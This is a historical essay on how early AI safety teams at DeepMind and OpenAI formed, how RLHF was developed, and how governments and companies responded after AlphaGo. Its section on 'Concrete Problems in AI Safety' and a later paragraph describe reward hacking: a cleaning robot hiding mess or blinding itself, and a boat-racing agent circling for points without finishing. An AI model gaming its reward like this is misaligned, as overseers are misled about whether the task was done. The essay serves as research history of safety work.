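Jan Leike, one of DeepMind's early safety researchers, did his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who had also supervised Legg, and then spent a short time at the Future of Humanity Institute (Wiblin, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). He left DeepMind in early 2021 after four years there (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*), which puts his arrival around the end of 2016. In March 2018 he described himself to Wiblin as part of DeepMind's "technical AI safety team". The group kept growing, and by December 2019 he led one of three teams working on the safety of advanced AI (Future of Life Institute, 2019, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*).

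OpenAI's team began with Dario Amodei, who moved there from Google Brain in July 2016. A year later he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks. Google Brain had no comparable team, only a few people interested in the subject, especially Chris Olah.

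### Five ways a cleaning robot could go wrong

Shortly before Amodei left Google, he and five others published a list of research problems that gave this small field much of its agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were concerned with accidents, meaning harm that nobody intends and that comes from poor design. They illustrated each problem with a robot that cleans an office:

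- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nothing in its goal mentions vases.
- **Reward hacking.** Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision or covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask people about every object it finds.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
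- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

In the first two cases, the designers gave the robot the wrong goal. In the third, the goal is right but impractical to check often. In the last two, the robot can cause harm even with the right goal, because it hasn't learned enough about its surroundings.

The obvious solutions tend to fail. Designers could penalise the robot for any change to the room, but it would then try to stop other people from changing things too. They could instead penalise it for having influence, measured by how many outcomes it can choose between. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the robot only two choices, so the penalty for having access to it would be small. The robot could also reduce its measured influence by smashing a vase, since it could then no longer choose whether to break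 the vase.

### Making safety look like ordinary research

Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligence only briefly. They thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and that it was usually better to start from practical problems with existing methods. For each problem, they suggested experiments that researchers could run straight away.

This was partly an attempt to win over other machine-learning researchers. Amodei told Wiblin that many of them thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their makers, or were afraid of encouraging that idea. He was also unhappy with how the existing safety community described the problem, because its talk of abstract utility functions didn't suggest anything to work on. Most people at OpenAI thought the issues were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could usefully work on them yet.

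The list gave those people a way to start. Each problem had a version they could study in existing systems and another that might matter for AGI. Amodei also stressed to jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that the work could be useful in itself. Researchers could therefore publish ordinary papers without making their careers depend on predictions about superintelligence. That mattered for hiring, because Amodei refused to accept weaker machine-learning skills from people who cared about safety. He said there were enough people who cared but too few very strong researchers.

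It is hard to say how many people the paper recruited. Amodei reported that some colleagues now saw what safety work could be, while others saw only normal machine learning with no clear connection to AGI. He admitted that the second group might be right, but said he would still have done some useful research. More than a year after the paper came out, his team still had only two members. He also thought very powerful systems would almost certainly have additional problems that this approach leaves out.

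But it did lead to experiments. *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017) presented several that January, using a collection of computer games. In one, a program learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there, scoring points without ever finishing the race. In December, Fortune (2017) reported that DeepMind was testing its algorithms in simple grid-based games to see whether the algorithms caused side effects and how to turn them off if they became dangerous. Amodei and colleagues had called for a similar set of toy environments to test safe exploration.

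### Learning what people prefer

OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for staff, but their safety researchers worked together. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike, Amodei, Legg and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described a way to train a program without writing down its goal.

The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The program acts, at first more or less at random, and a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better one.
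2. A separate neural network learns to predict rewards that would explain the person's choices.
3. The program learns by reinforcement learning to get as much of this predicted reward as possible. It then produces new clips for the person to compare.

If the network predicts a total reward of A for the first clip and B for the second, the probability that the person prefers the first is

P = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

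Suppose A is 2 and B is 1. The predicted chance that the person chooses the first clip is then 73%. People make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which lowers this to 71%. If the person chooses the second clip, training raises the network's predicted rewards for behaviour like that and lowers them for behaviour like the first. Elo ratings work in much the same way.

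| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but often worse than with the real score |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
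| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Worked much of the time, but changes of background confused the program |

The Atari games were the same seven that DeepMind had used in 2013. In Enduro the program did better with human feedback than with the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

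The last three tasks in the table are the most interesting, because it isn't clear how to write a reward for a good backflip. But the researchers judged those clips themselves, while contractors who knew nothing about the method gave most of the feedback on the standard tasks.

The people giving feedback saw less than 1% of what the program did. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Earlier researchers had trained programs on human preferences, but only for much simpler behaviour.

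People had to give feedback throughout training. When they gave it only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Companies later used this general method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots.

Christiano and colleagues cited AlphaGo in their first sentence as an example of success where the reward is well specified, and wanted to know what to do when it isn't. They described their method as a special case of the game that Stuart Russell's group had proposed a year earlier, one where the person can only state preferences. They took the problem from Russell, Bostrom and their own earlier paper, and used AlphaGo to help explain it.

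### Why did the hiring happen in 2016?

The founders' beliefs explain why DeepMind and OpenAI were willing to employ safety researchers. But they don't explain when the hiring happened, at least at DeepMind, because Legg had been worried about AI risk for years before most of the safety team arrived.

One thing that had changed was the supply of people. In 2014 almost everyone working on AI safety was at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. AI Impacts notes that several important researchers then moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from those two institutes and the Future of Life Institute. Leike's career fits this pattern. So does Christiano's, since a grant from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition supported his work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* before he joined OpenAI's staff. (OpenAI also paid for a little of that work, so it was funding safety research slightly before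 Amodei arrived.)

Outside funders encouraged the work in less formal ways too. The paper's first three authors, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were the friends who had advised Karnofsky on how soon to expect transformative AI. They thanked him and two of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy for helpful discussions. The foundation's $30 million grant to OpenAI came eight months after Amodei joined, so it can't have started the safety team, but it may have helped the team grow.

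The best evidence about AlphaGo's influence on Amodei is an interview from August 2016, less than six months after the Seoul match. He told Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, that his interest in safety began with the way neural networks fail. A speech recogniser he trained on American accents could be almost as good as a person on those accents but do terribly on others. Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. He mentioned AlphaGo only when explaining what an objective is, using its goal of winning games as an example.

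He did say that he had become particularly interested in reinforcement learning "in the last year", which is when AlphaGo had its victories, and they probably made some impression on him. But his examples of why this kind of learning might be dangerous were robots, self-driving cars and a system that controlled power in Google's data centres, which all act on the physical world, unlike a Go program. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also seems to give Go little weight, since it lists Go last of four areas of rapid progress, after vision, video games and autonomous vehicles.

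An effect is more plausible at DeepMind, where most of the safety researchers arrived about nine months after the match. AlphaGo may have attracted people who wanted to be near the most advanced systems, or made the company's managers see safety as more urgent. But the growing supply of researchers would explain the timing equally well.

DeepMind's success had a clearer effect on the market for researchers who could make AI more capable. In the February 2016 emails about pay in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk attributed DeepMind's progress to "the talent level over there", and neither he nor Brockman mentioned hiring for safety. The closest they came was mentioning Ian Goodfellow, who studied how tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network, but they wanted him because he was one of the top scientists in the field.

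As a result, far fewer people worked on safety than on other projects. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo alone, about five times as many as it had working on safety at the end of 2016. In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, two of whom were on the safety team.

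## How did governments respond to AlphaGo?

On 17 March 2016, two days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, announced that her government would spend 1 trillion won (roughly $860 million) on AI over five years. This is the clearest case of AlphaGo changing what a government did. The White House and a committee of British MPs also took up AI within two months of the match, but they gave other reasons.

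### The "AlphaGo shock"

Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes Park as calling Korean society "ironically lucky" because it had learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. The announcement therefore passes the two tests that most of the institutions in earlier sections fail: it came after the match, and the person responsible gave the match as a reason.

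Press coverage of the plan was mostly about industry. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, several private companies, including Samsung and LG, were setting up a research institute near Seoul, and the government would pay for its core projects. A new council of 20 civil servants and industry experts would coordinate the country's research. Park wanted new industries and jobs. Neither article mentions funding for AI safety.

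AlphaGo was not the only reason for the trillion won in spending. The institute was reportedly already in preparation, and the match sped it up. Two days is also very little time to plan five years of spending, so officials were probably drawing on existing plans or hadn't yet worked out the details.

Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, told British MPs in May 2016 that South Korea had already been investing $100 million a year in robotics and AI for about a decade (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). The new programme works out at about $170 million a year. If Nelson's figure is right and the new money replaced the old, the increase was less than half of the announced sum. The two figures may not cover the same things, though, because Nelson's included robotics.

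Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, remembered the earlier period differently. He told the South China Morning Post in 2017 (*Now it's personal*) that officials hadn't paid much attention to AI before the match, and that investing in it became "a popular government catchphrase" afterwards. Both men could be right if the earlier money went mostly to robots. AlphaGo seems to have made the government's AI programme larger and faster in either case.

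It's less clear how much the programme achieved. An anonymous machine-learning professor complained that most of the money would go to companies, and that companies weren't interested in research itself. In 2017 Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor at the Korean university KAIST, said there had been "little change" in the country's AI, although the government and businesses had started to see why it mattered.

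### Did AlphaGo shape China's AI plan?

China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national plan for developing AI in July 2017. This was sixteen months after the match in Seoul and two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The timing makes it plausible that AlphaGo influenced the plan, but doesn't establish that it did.

By the end of March 2016, after the Seoul match, the Chinese Go Association and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence had held a forum in Beijing on the "AlphaGo War between Man and Machine". Attendees said a Chinese team would challenge AlphaGo by the end of the year, according to Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google's AlphaGo* (2016). The forum shows that Chinese researchers and Go players, who had their own reasons to care, noticed the match, but it doesn't show that ministers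 changed their plans.

China was also interested in AI before the match. The State Council's "Internet Plus" guidelines listed AI as a priority in July 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. Baidu had hired Andrew Ng, a former Google engineer, in 2014. AlphaGo can't have introduced the subject to Chinese policymakers, though it may have made them more ambitious.

AlphaGo's effect on the Chinese plan is hard to isolate because the plan came so long after the match. By July 2017 its drafters could have been responding to AlphaGo, to the growth of Chinese AI companies, or to the national research strategy that the United States had published the previous October. Park's statement settles the question for South Korea because she made it within days of the match and mentioned the match by name. Without a similar statement from the Chinese drafters, an effect of AlphaGo on their plan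 is plausible but unproven.

### Five workshops in the United States

On 3 May 2016, seven weeks after the Seoul match, the White House announced a new committee on AI and a series of public workshops. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, said that "a series of breakthroughs in the research community and industry" had recently spurred momentum and investment, according to *White House to commence artificial intelligence workshops*, a notice from the privacy association IAPP. AlphaGo could well have been one of the breakthroughs he meant, but the phrase fits advances in image and speech recognition equally well.

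The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy planned four workshops but held five, each with partners. The first was on 24 May, earlier than the June date in the table of decisions.

| Date in 2016 | Place | Partners | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | University of Washington; National Economic Council | Law and governance |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AAAI; Computing Community Consortium | AI for social good |
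| 23 June | Palo Alto | Stanford University | Emerging topics and benefits to society |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Carnegie Mellon University | Technology, safety and control |
| 7 July | New York | New York University; National Economic Council | Social and economic effects |

More than 2,000 people attended the events in person. Safety was the main subject only in Pittsburgh, where Carnegie Mellon announced that 17 technical experts would discuss how to keep AI systems safe and under control (Spice). One speaker was Dario Amodei, whose paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had come out that month. It used a cleaning robot to illustrate how AI systems could cause accidents.

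The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments, officially summarized all this in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016. The report has 23 recommendations, on subjects from air traffic control to the training of computer scientists, and contains no reference to AlphaGo by name.

That omission is much stronger evidence than the absence of Go from OpenAI's launch statement, since by October 2016 everyone involved had heard of the match. An obvious place to mention it was the council's short history of AI, which includes Deep Blue's victory at chess and the IBM program that won *Jeopardy!*. But the history's example of the current wave of progress, which it dates to about 2010, is the falling error rate in the ImageNet contest. The council lists "playing strategic games" among several things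 that specialised AI could do, and mentions DeepMind in a footnote about autonomous weapons.

The White House reports had forerunners that were missing from the table of decisions, which is why, on dates alone, the reports had seemed among the most likely products of AlphaGo. The council wrote that its work built on three earlier White House reports about big data, the first from May 2014, which had raised the same worries about fairness and accountability. The largest AI spending plan it described was a proposed $3.9 billion to research and deploy automated and connected vehicles, which the Department of Transportation had announced on 14 January 2016, about two weeks before the public heard of AlphaGo.

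The council published a companion document on the same day, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016). Officials had ordered it on 15 June to set priorities for federal research, especially where companies were unlikely to invest. The third of its seven strategies concerns ethics and law, and the fourth concerns safety and security. Its introduction attributes AI's growing prominence to better statistical methods, more data and faster computers.

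The White House published the last document in the series, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), on 20 December. It dealt with jobs and had been recommended in the October report. The White House expected automation to make the country richer but called for "aggressive policy action" to help the workers it would harm.

### What the White House concluded about superintelligence

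The National Science and Technology Council's October report explained superintelligence, the idea of an intelligence explosion, and the fear that people might lose control of their future or die out. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

One reason was that the council expected it to take at least decades to build an AI system as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. It called this the consensus of private-sector experts. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and the US chief technology officer called such a system "very unlikely" within 20 years.

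The council was more relaxed than Karnofsky, who gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance, although "very unlikely" isn't a number and the two kinds of AI aren't quite the same. The council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040. That was only 24 years away, and it's hard to see how something could be very unlikely within 20 years but as likely as not within 24. The council fairly described such predictions as highly uncertain, but that uncertainty is a reason to give the early dates some weight.

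The other reason was that the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

A cleaning robot that covers up a mess to earn its reward is a present-day example of a problem that might be catastrophic in a more powerful machine, and research on the robot might help with the more powerful machine. The council quoted all five problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and recommended that AI and safety professionals build "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

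But the argument works only if the amount of effort doesn't matter. Someone who sees a real chance of losing control of AI would want to spend a lot more on safety, and start sooner, than someone mainly worried about bugs in self-driving cars. The council reported that the federal government spent about $1.1 billion on AI research in 2015. It recommended a steady increase but didn't say how much of the money should go to safety.

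The report's most direct response to long-term risk was to recommend that the government watch for signs that general AI was approaching. Researchers had suggested three kinds of milestone:

- a system that succeeds at broad and messy tasks, such as a robot that can do all the housework
- a single method that replaces several specialised ones
- progress on a specific obstacle, such as getting a system to apply what it has learned to a new kind of task.

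AlphaGo was none of these. By the standards that researchers gave the White House, the match in Seoul wasn't much of a warning.

The council also noted that monitoring would get harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. AlphaGo would have been a good example, since DeepMind had kept the win over Fan Hui secret.

### Who put superintelligence on the agenda?

The council said these fears had recently drawn attention because of "pronouncements from some influential industry leaders". In an interview with *Wired* that autumn, excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), President Obama said that everyone had spoken to "folks like Elon Musk who are concerned about the superintelligent machine". He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer problems, but he saw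 "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show it coming. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, so the president's explanation fits the chronology in earlier sections better than it fits the idea that AlphaGo prompted the concern.

AlphaGo came up in the 161 responses to a White House request for public comments. One response was from AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers. AAAI wrote that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. It complained that recent successes on narrow problems, such as those of AlphaGo and IBM's Watson, had created a "false perception" that AI systems had general, human-level intelligence.

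This is some evidence that AlphaGo was making people more worried, since AAAI wouldn't have complained about a reaction it hadn't seen. But AAAI mentioned the program to tell the government not to be alarmed. In the same response, AAAI said that research was "urgently needed" to make AI safer, and warned that losing control of AI systems was a real engineering problem, especially where they act faster than people can follow. Like many signatories of the 2015 open letter, AAAI supported safety research without accepting the argument about superintelligence.

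Other respondents did accept it. Bostrom recommended four topics that he called "shovel ready": scalable oversight, safe interruption, reward hacking and learning what people value. He cited recent work by Christiano, by Orseau and Armstrong, and by Russell's group at Berkeley. Ian Goodfellow, by then at OpenAI, asked for public money for research on aligning AI with its users' values, so that the field could start before serious problems occurred. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted researchers to learn from computer security, where people routinely attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Building something and seeing what happens had worked well in machine learning, but he thought it would be a bad way to develop a superintelligent machine.

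Business groups and think tanks were less receptive. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines could become conscious, the misunderstanding Russell had complained about in 2014. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". But a response from Boeing said that artificial general intelligence had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

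MIRI called the October report "very promising", even though the report advised the government not to let superintelligence drive policy. The White House was now discussing MIRI's concerns, which people had found silly a few years earlier, and recommending research.

### A British inquiry opens a week after the match

The Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, began an inquiry into AI on 22 March 2016, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. That was one week after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo, so AlphaGo looks like an obvious trigger.

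The MPs gave a different reason for their inquiry. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), they explained that they had asked the government, as part of a routine exercise, for a short statement of the evidence behind its policy on AI. The government couldn't produce one, so they decided to look into the subject themselves. The report doesn't date the request, but it probably came before the match, because the week after the match would have left little time to ask for the statement, learn that there wasn't one and draw up terms for an inquiry.

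The British government's neglect certainly predated AlphaGo. In 2013 it named robotics and autonomous systems as one of "eight great technologies" in which Britain would lead the world. In March 2015 it promised a council to provide leadership, but by the autumn of 2016 it still hadn't set one up.

The committee's interest in the dangers of AI seems to have come more from Elon Musk's warnings than from AlphaGo. Nicola Blackwood, its chair, opened the first hearing on 24 May by quoting Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". A witness, the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton, brought up the AlphaGo match. He was worried that only the losing human could explain what had happened.

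The committee published its report on 12 October, the same day as the White House. Unlike the White House report, it discussed AlphaGo by name, on its first page of argument, and called the win "a watershed moment". It took its description of Go as a "grand challenge" from DeepMind's evidence, and members had visited the company's offices. In the next paragraph, it used AlphaGo to illustrate AI's limits, since the program could only play Go. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, did the same in her comments on publication, according to Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

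The report's most useful discussion of AlphaGo is about transparency. One of AlphaGo's moves was so unusual that commentators thought the program had malfunctioned. AlphaGo couldn't explain the move, and people couldn't fully reconstruct the reasons for it. The committee wrote that the lack of an explanation doesn't matter in a board game but would matter if a similar system were choosing a patient's treatment. Several witnesses wanted AI systems to give reasons that people could inspect.

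This is AlphaGo's best-documented contribution to any government's thinking about risk, and it's a modest one. The committee needed an example of a machine making a good decision for unknown reasons, and AlphaGo was a famous one. The committee would probably have reached the same view without AlphaGo, because medical and financial systems raised the problem more directly and European law was about to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

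### What MPs heard about existential risk

The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the smaller Global Priorities Project submitted evidence together. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Future of Humanity Institute, answered questions in person.

Blackwood asked him how close general-purpose intelligent machines were. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, he replied that the average expert in several surveys gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He admitted that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists, but he thought they knew the technology better than outsiders. He didn't use AlphaGo to support these dates.

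He told MPs it was too early to try to settle the long-term questions. But rules tend to last, so he wanted any new ones to keep working even if AI became radically more capable. He also said that Britain led the world in research on these questions, citing the Oxford and Cambridge centres as evidence.

The four organisations asked for a commission like the one led by Mary Warnock, which had examined the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. The committee recommended a similar body, a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence based at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. It would draw up principles for AI and advise the government on any limits AI might need. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers and members of the public as well as scientists.

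The existential-risk groups therefore had some influence on the form of the proposal, but little on its subject. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking, Russell and others that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. But the issues it listed as needing serious attention were checking that systems work, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. It thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field. The Oxford Martin School (2016), whose researchers had given evidence, summarised the report's concerns as transparency, bias and accountability.

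The idea of a commission also predated the match in Seoul. Geoff Mulgan, chief executive of the innovation charity Nesta, had published a proposal for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" a month earlier, in February 2016. The committee had already persuaded the government to create a Council of Data Ethics, following an earlier inquiry into big data.

The government replied to the report on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament. It didn't set up the commission the MPs had described, but in its November 2017 budget it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had a similar advisory role. The House of Lords held an inquiry into AI in 2017 and 2018. By then so much else had happened in AI that the inquiry is very weak evidence of the effect of AlphaGo's March 2016 match.

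### Why South Korea reacted differently

The table compares the evidence for and against AlphaGo as a cause in the four countries.

| Country | Response | For AlphaGo as a cause | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 trillion won for AI, March 2016 | The president named it, two days after the match | The institute was already in preparation |
| China | National AI plan, July 2017 | The plan followed AlphaGo's matches in Seoul and Wuzhen | AI was already a priority in 2015 |
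| United States | Workshops from May 2016, three reports | The announcement came seven weeks after the match | The main report doesn't name it and builds on work from 2014 |
| United Kingdom | Commons inquiry, March to October 2016 | The inquiry opened a week after the match, and MPs called it a watershed | MPs gave another reason for starting |

A focusing event draws attention to a problem, but people can disagree about what the problem is. After a foreign company beat a national hero at a game that Koreans care about, Park concluded that South Korea was falling behind, and the solution to that problem is more AI. For someone worried about losing control of AI, her response might even have made things worse, because it added another competitor to the race to develop it.

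The United States had less reason to think it was behind, since AlphaGo belonged to Google. The US government had spent more on AI research in 2015 alone than South Korea was promising to spend over five years. Even so, many Americans at the workshops wanted more. Jason Furman, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said in New York that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough" of it.

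The material on safety in the American and British reports came mostly from people already working on it. Both reports cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and both drew evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute. AlphaGo may have made officials more willing to spend a summer on AI, and so more likely to listen to these people. Felten referred to "breakthroughs" without naming them, so AlphaGo could have been among them. But the officials and MPs who talked about superintelligence mentioned Musk, Hawking and surveys of experts, and when they mentioned AlphaGo, they were usually pointing out how little else it could do.

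## Why did companies and professional bodies write AI principles in 2016 and 2017?

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would study AI and recommend good practice. In December the engineers' association IEEE published a draft guide to the ethics of AI, and in January 2017 a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles. The Partnership looked like one of the most likely results of AlphaGo in the table of decisions, because it came six months after the Seoul match and the table showed no forerunner. But the companies may also have been responding to other AI news. A chatbot, a car and a piece of court software had all gone wrong in public in spring 2016, and companies had begun to worry about regulation.

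### What went wrong in 2016

On 23 March, eight days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Tay learned from the people it talked to, and some of them taught it racist abuse. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

On 7 May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. The system failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky, according to WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most people first heard of the crash at the end of June, when Tesla disclosed that the US road-safety agency was looking into it.

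On 23 May the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of software that courts used to predict whether defendants would commit more crimes. ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with their later records. Among those who didn't reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants.

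The software's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 60% of those labelled high-risk reoffend and 20% of those labelled low-risk do. If the software labels 50 people in one group high-risk, 20 of the 60 who don't reoffend get that label, or 33%. If it labels only 20 people in the other group high-risk, the figure is 8 out of 72, or 11%. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and that decision isn't purely technical.

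All three cases involved systems that people were already using. If these cases were the main reason for the new principles, the principles would probably be mostly about bias, reliability and accountability, with little about superintelligence.

### Five competitors form a partnership

Researchers from the five companies had been meeting to discuss AI's effects on jobs, transport and war, according to *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (The New York Times, 1 September 2016). Their model was the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and campaign groups work together on free expression and privacy.

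The companies that founded the Partnership on AI planned a board of ten, with one seat for each company and the rest for academics and non-profits. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, were the first co-chairs. DeepMind had asked to take part separately from Google, but Suleyman filled Google's seat. Apple joined soon afterwards, and six directors from non-profits joined the board in 2017, according to Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The companies promised several years of funding but didn't disclose the amount.

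The Partnership would work on fairness, transparency, privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and reliability. It did not intend to lobby governments, according to Parloff's *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (2016). It published eight tenets, including one opposing any use of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. Horvitz told Xconomy (*Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, 2016) that he had sensed "some legal review going on" at other companies while the tenets were being drafted.

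The group's list of topics didn't include existential risk. Work on reliability could in principle cover keeping control of very capable machines, but Guruduth Banavar of IBM told WRVO that the group's goals were near-term. The president of AAAI, which was getting a seat, hoped the group would avoid "distant doomsday scenarios."

### What the founders gave as their reasons

Horvitz said that research on AI's social effects had not kept up with the technology. He worried about programs that learn hidden biases from their data, and about medical software that can't show a doctor why it rated a patient as high-risk. He told Xconomy that AI had been at an "inflection point" for five to seven years because of more data, faster computers and better algorithms. That would put the start between 2009 and 2011, well before AlphaGo.

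Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote about public engagement and accountability, and mentioned neither AlphaGo nor any of the year's accidents. AlphaGo was his company's most famous achievement, so he had no reason to leave it out if it had been a motive. The omission of the accidents is weaker evidence, because Horvitz worked for Microsoft and would hardly have wanted to remind reporters of Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. Journalists covering the launch added Tay, the Tesla crash and Go as background of their own.

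Horvitz (2017) came closest to ProPublica's subject. His July editorial, *AI, people, and society*, which The Living Library reprinted in part, listed biased classifiers in health care and criminal justice among the nearer-term problems.

The Partnership also had a forerunner in the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, which three of the Partnership's five company representatives, Horvitz, Suleyman and Francesca Rossi of IBM, had helped to organise. The research scientists had been talking for "the past year or so" before the launch, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, so they probably started before the public heard of AlphaGo. Yann LeCun, Facebook's representative, had also held a conference in New York on the future of AI on 11 January 2016 (Tegmark, 2016, *The Future of AI*), sixteen days before the *Nature* paper.

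The companies began to discuss a formal non-profit in 2016, though eWeek doesn't say in which month. AlphaGo or Tay might have encouraged that step, but there is better evidence for fear of regulation. The New York Times reported that one of the industry's main concerns was that regulators might "jump in", and that the companies wanted a "self-policing organization". By then the White House was preparing its report on AI. The companies were also worried about public opinion. Quartz's *Facebook Google Amazon IBM and Microsoft created a partnership to make AI* listed the fears they hoped to head off: lost jobs, concentrated wealth and a superintelligence bent on world domination. Superintelligence therefore played a part in the Partnership's founding, but mainly as a public fear that the companies wanted to calm.

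### The engineers' draft

IEEE has over 400,000 members and writes many of the technical standards that electronic devices follow. It began informal work on the ethics of AI in late 2015 and publicly launched its initiative in April 2016, according to Newman (2017) in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*. The launch came soon after the Seoul match and Tay, but the work had started before either. Newman, a senior director at IEEE's standards association, said the initiative's purpose was to get beyond "both the fear and the uncritical admiration" of such technology.

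IEEE published the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016, with contributions from more than a hundred people. Eight committees each wrote a section listing problems and possible solutions. The page counts give a rough idea of what mattered most to them.

| Section | Pages | One of the problems it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | 7 | Making sure that AI systems are accountable |
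| Building values into machines | 14 | Biases that disadvantage some groups |
| Research and design methods | 13 | Degree courses that leave out ethics |
| General AI and superintelligence | 7 | The difficulty of adding safety to a capable system later |
| Personal data | 12 | Trivial-looking data that reveals private facts |
| Autonomous weapons | 12 | Attacks that nobody can trace |
| Economics and humanitarian issues | 9 | Technology that changes faster than workers can retrain |
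| Law | 6 | Legal responsibility for harm |

Seven of the 80 pages are about superintelligence. That section warns that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. It also says that future AI might be transformative in the sense Karnofsky had defined in May. The other pages are mostly about problems that existing systems could cause.

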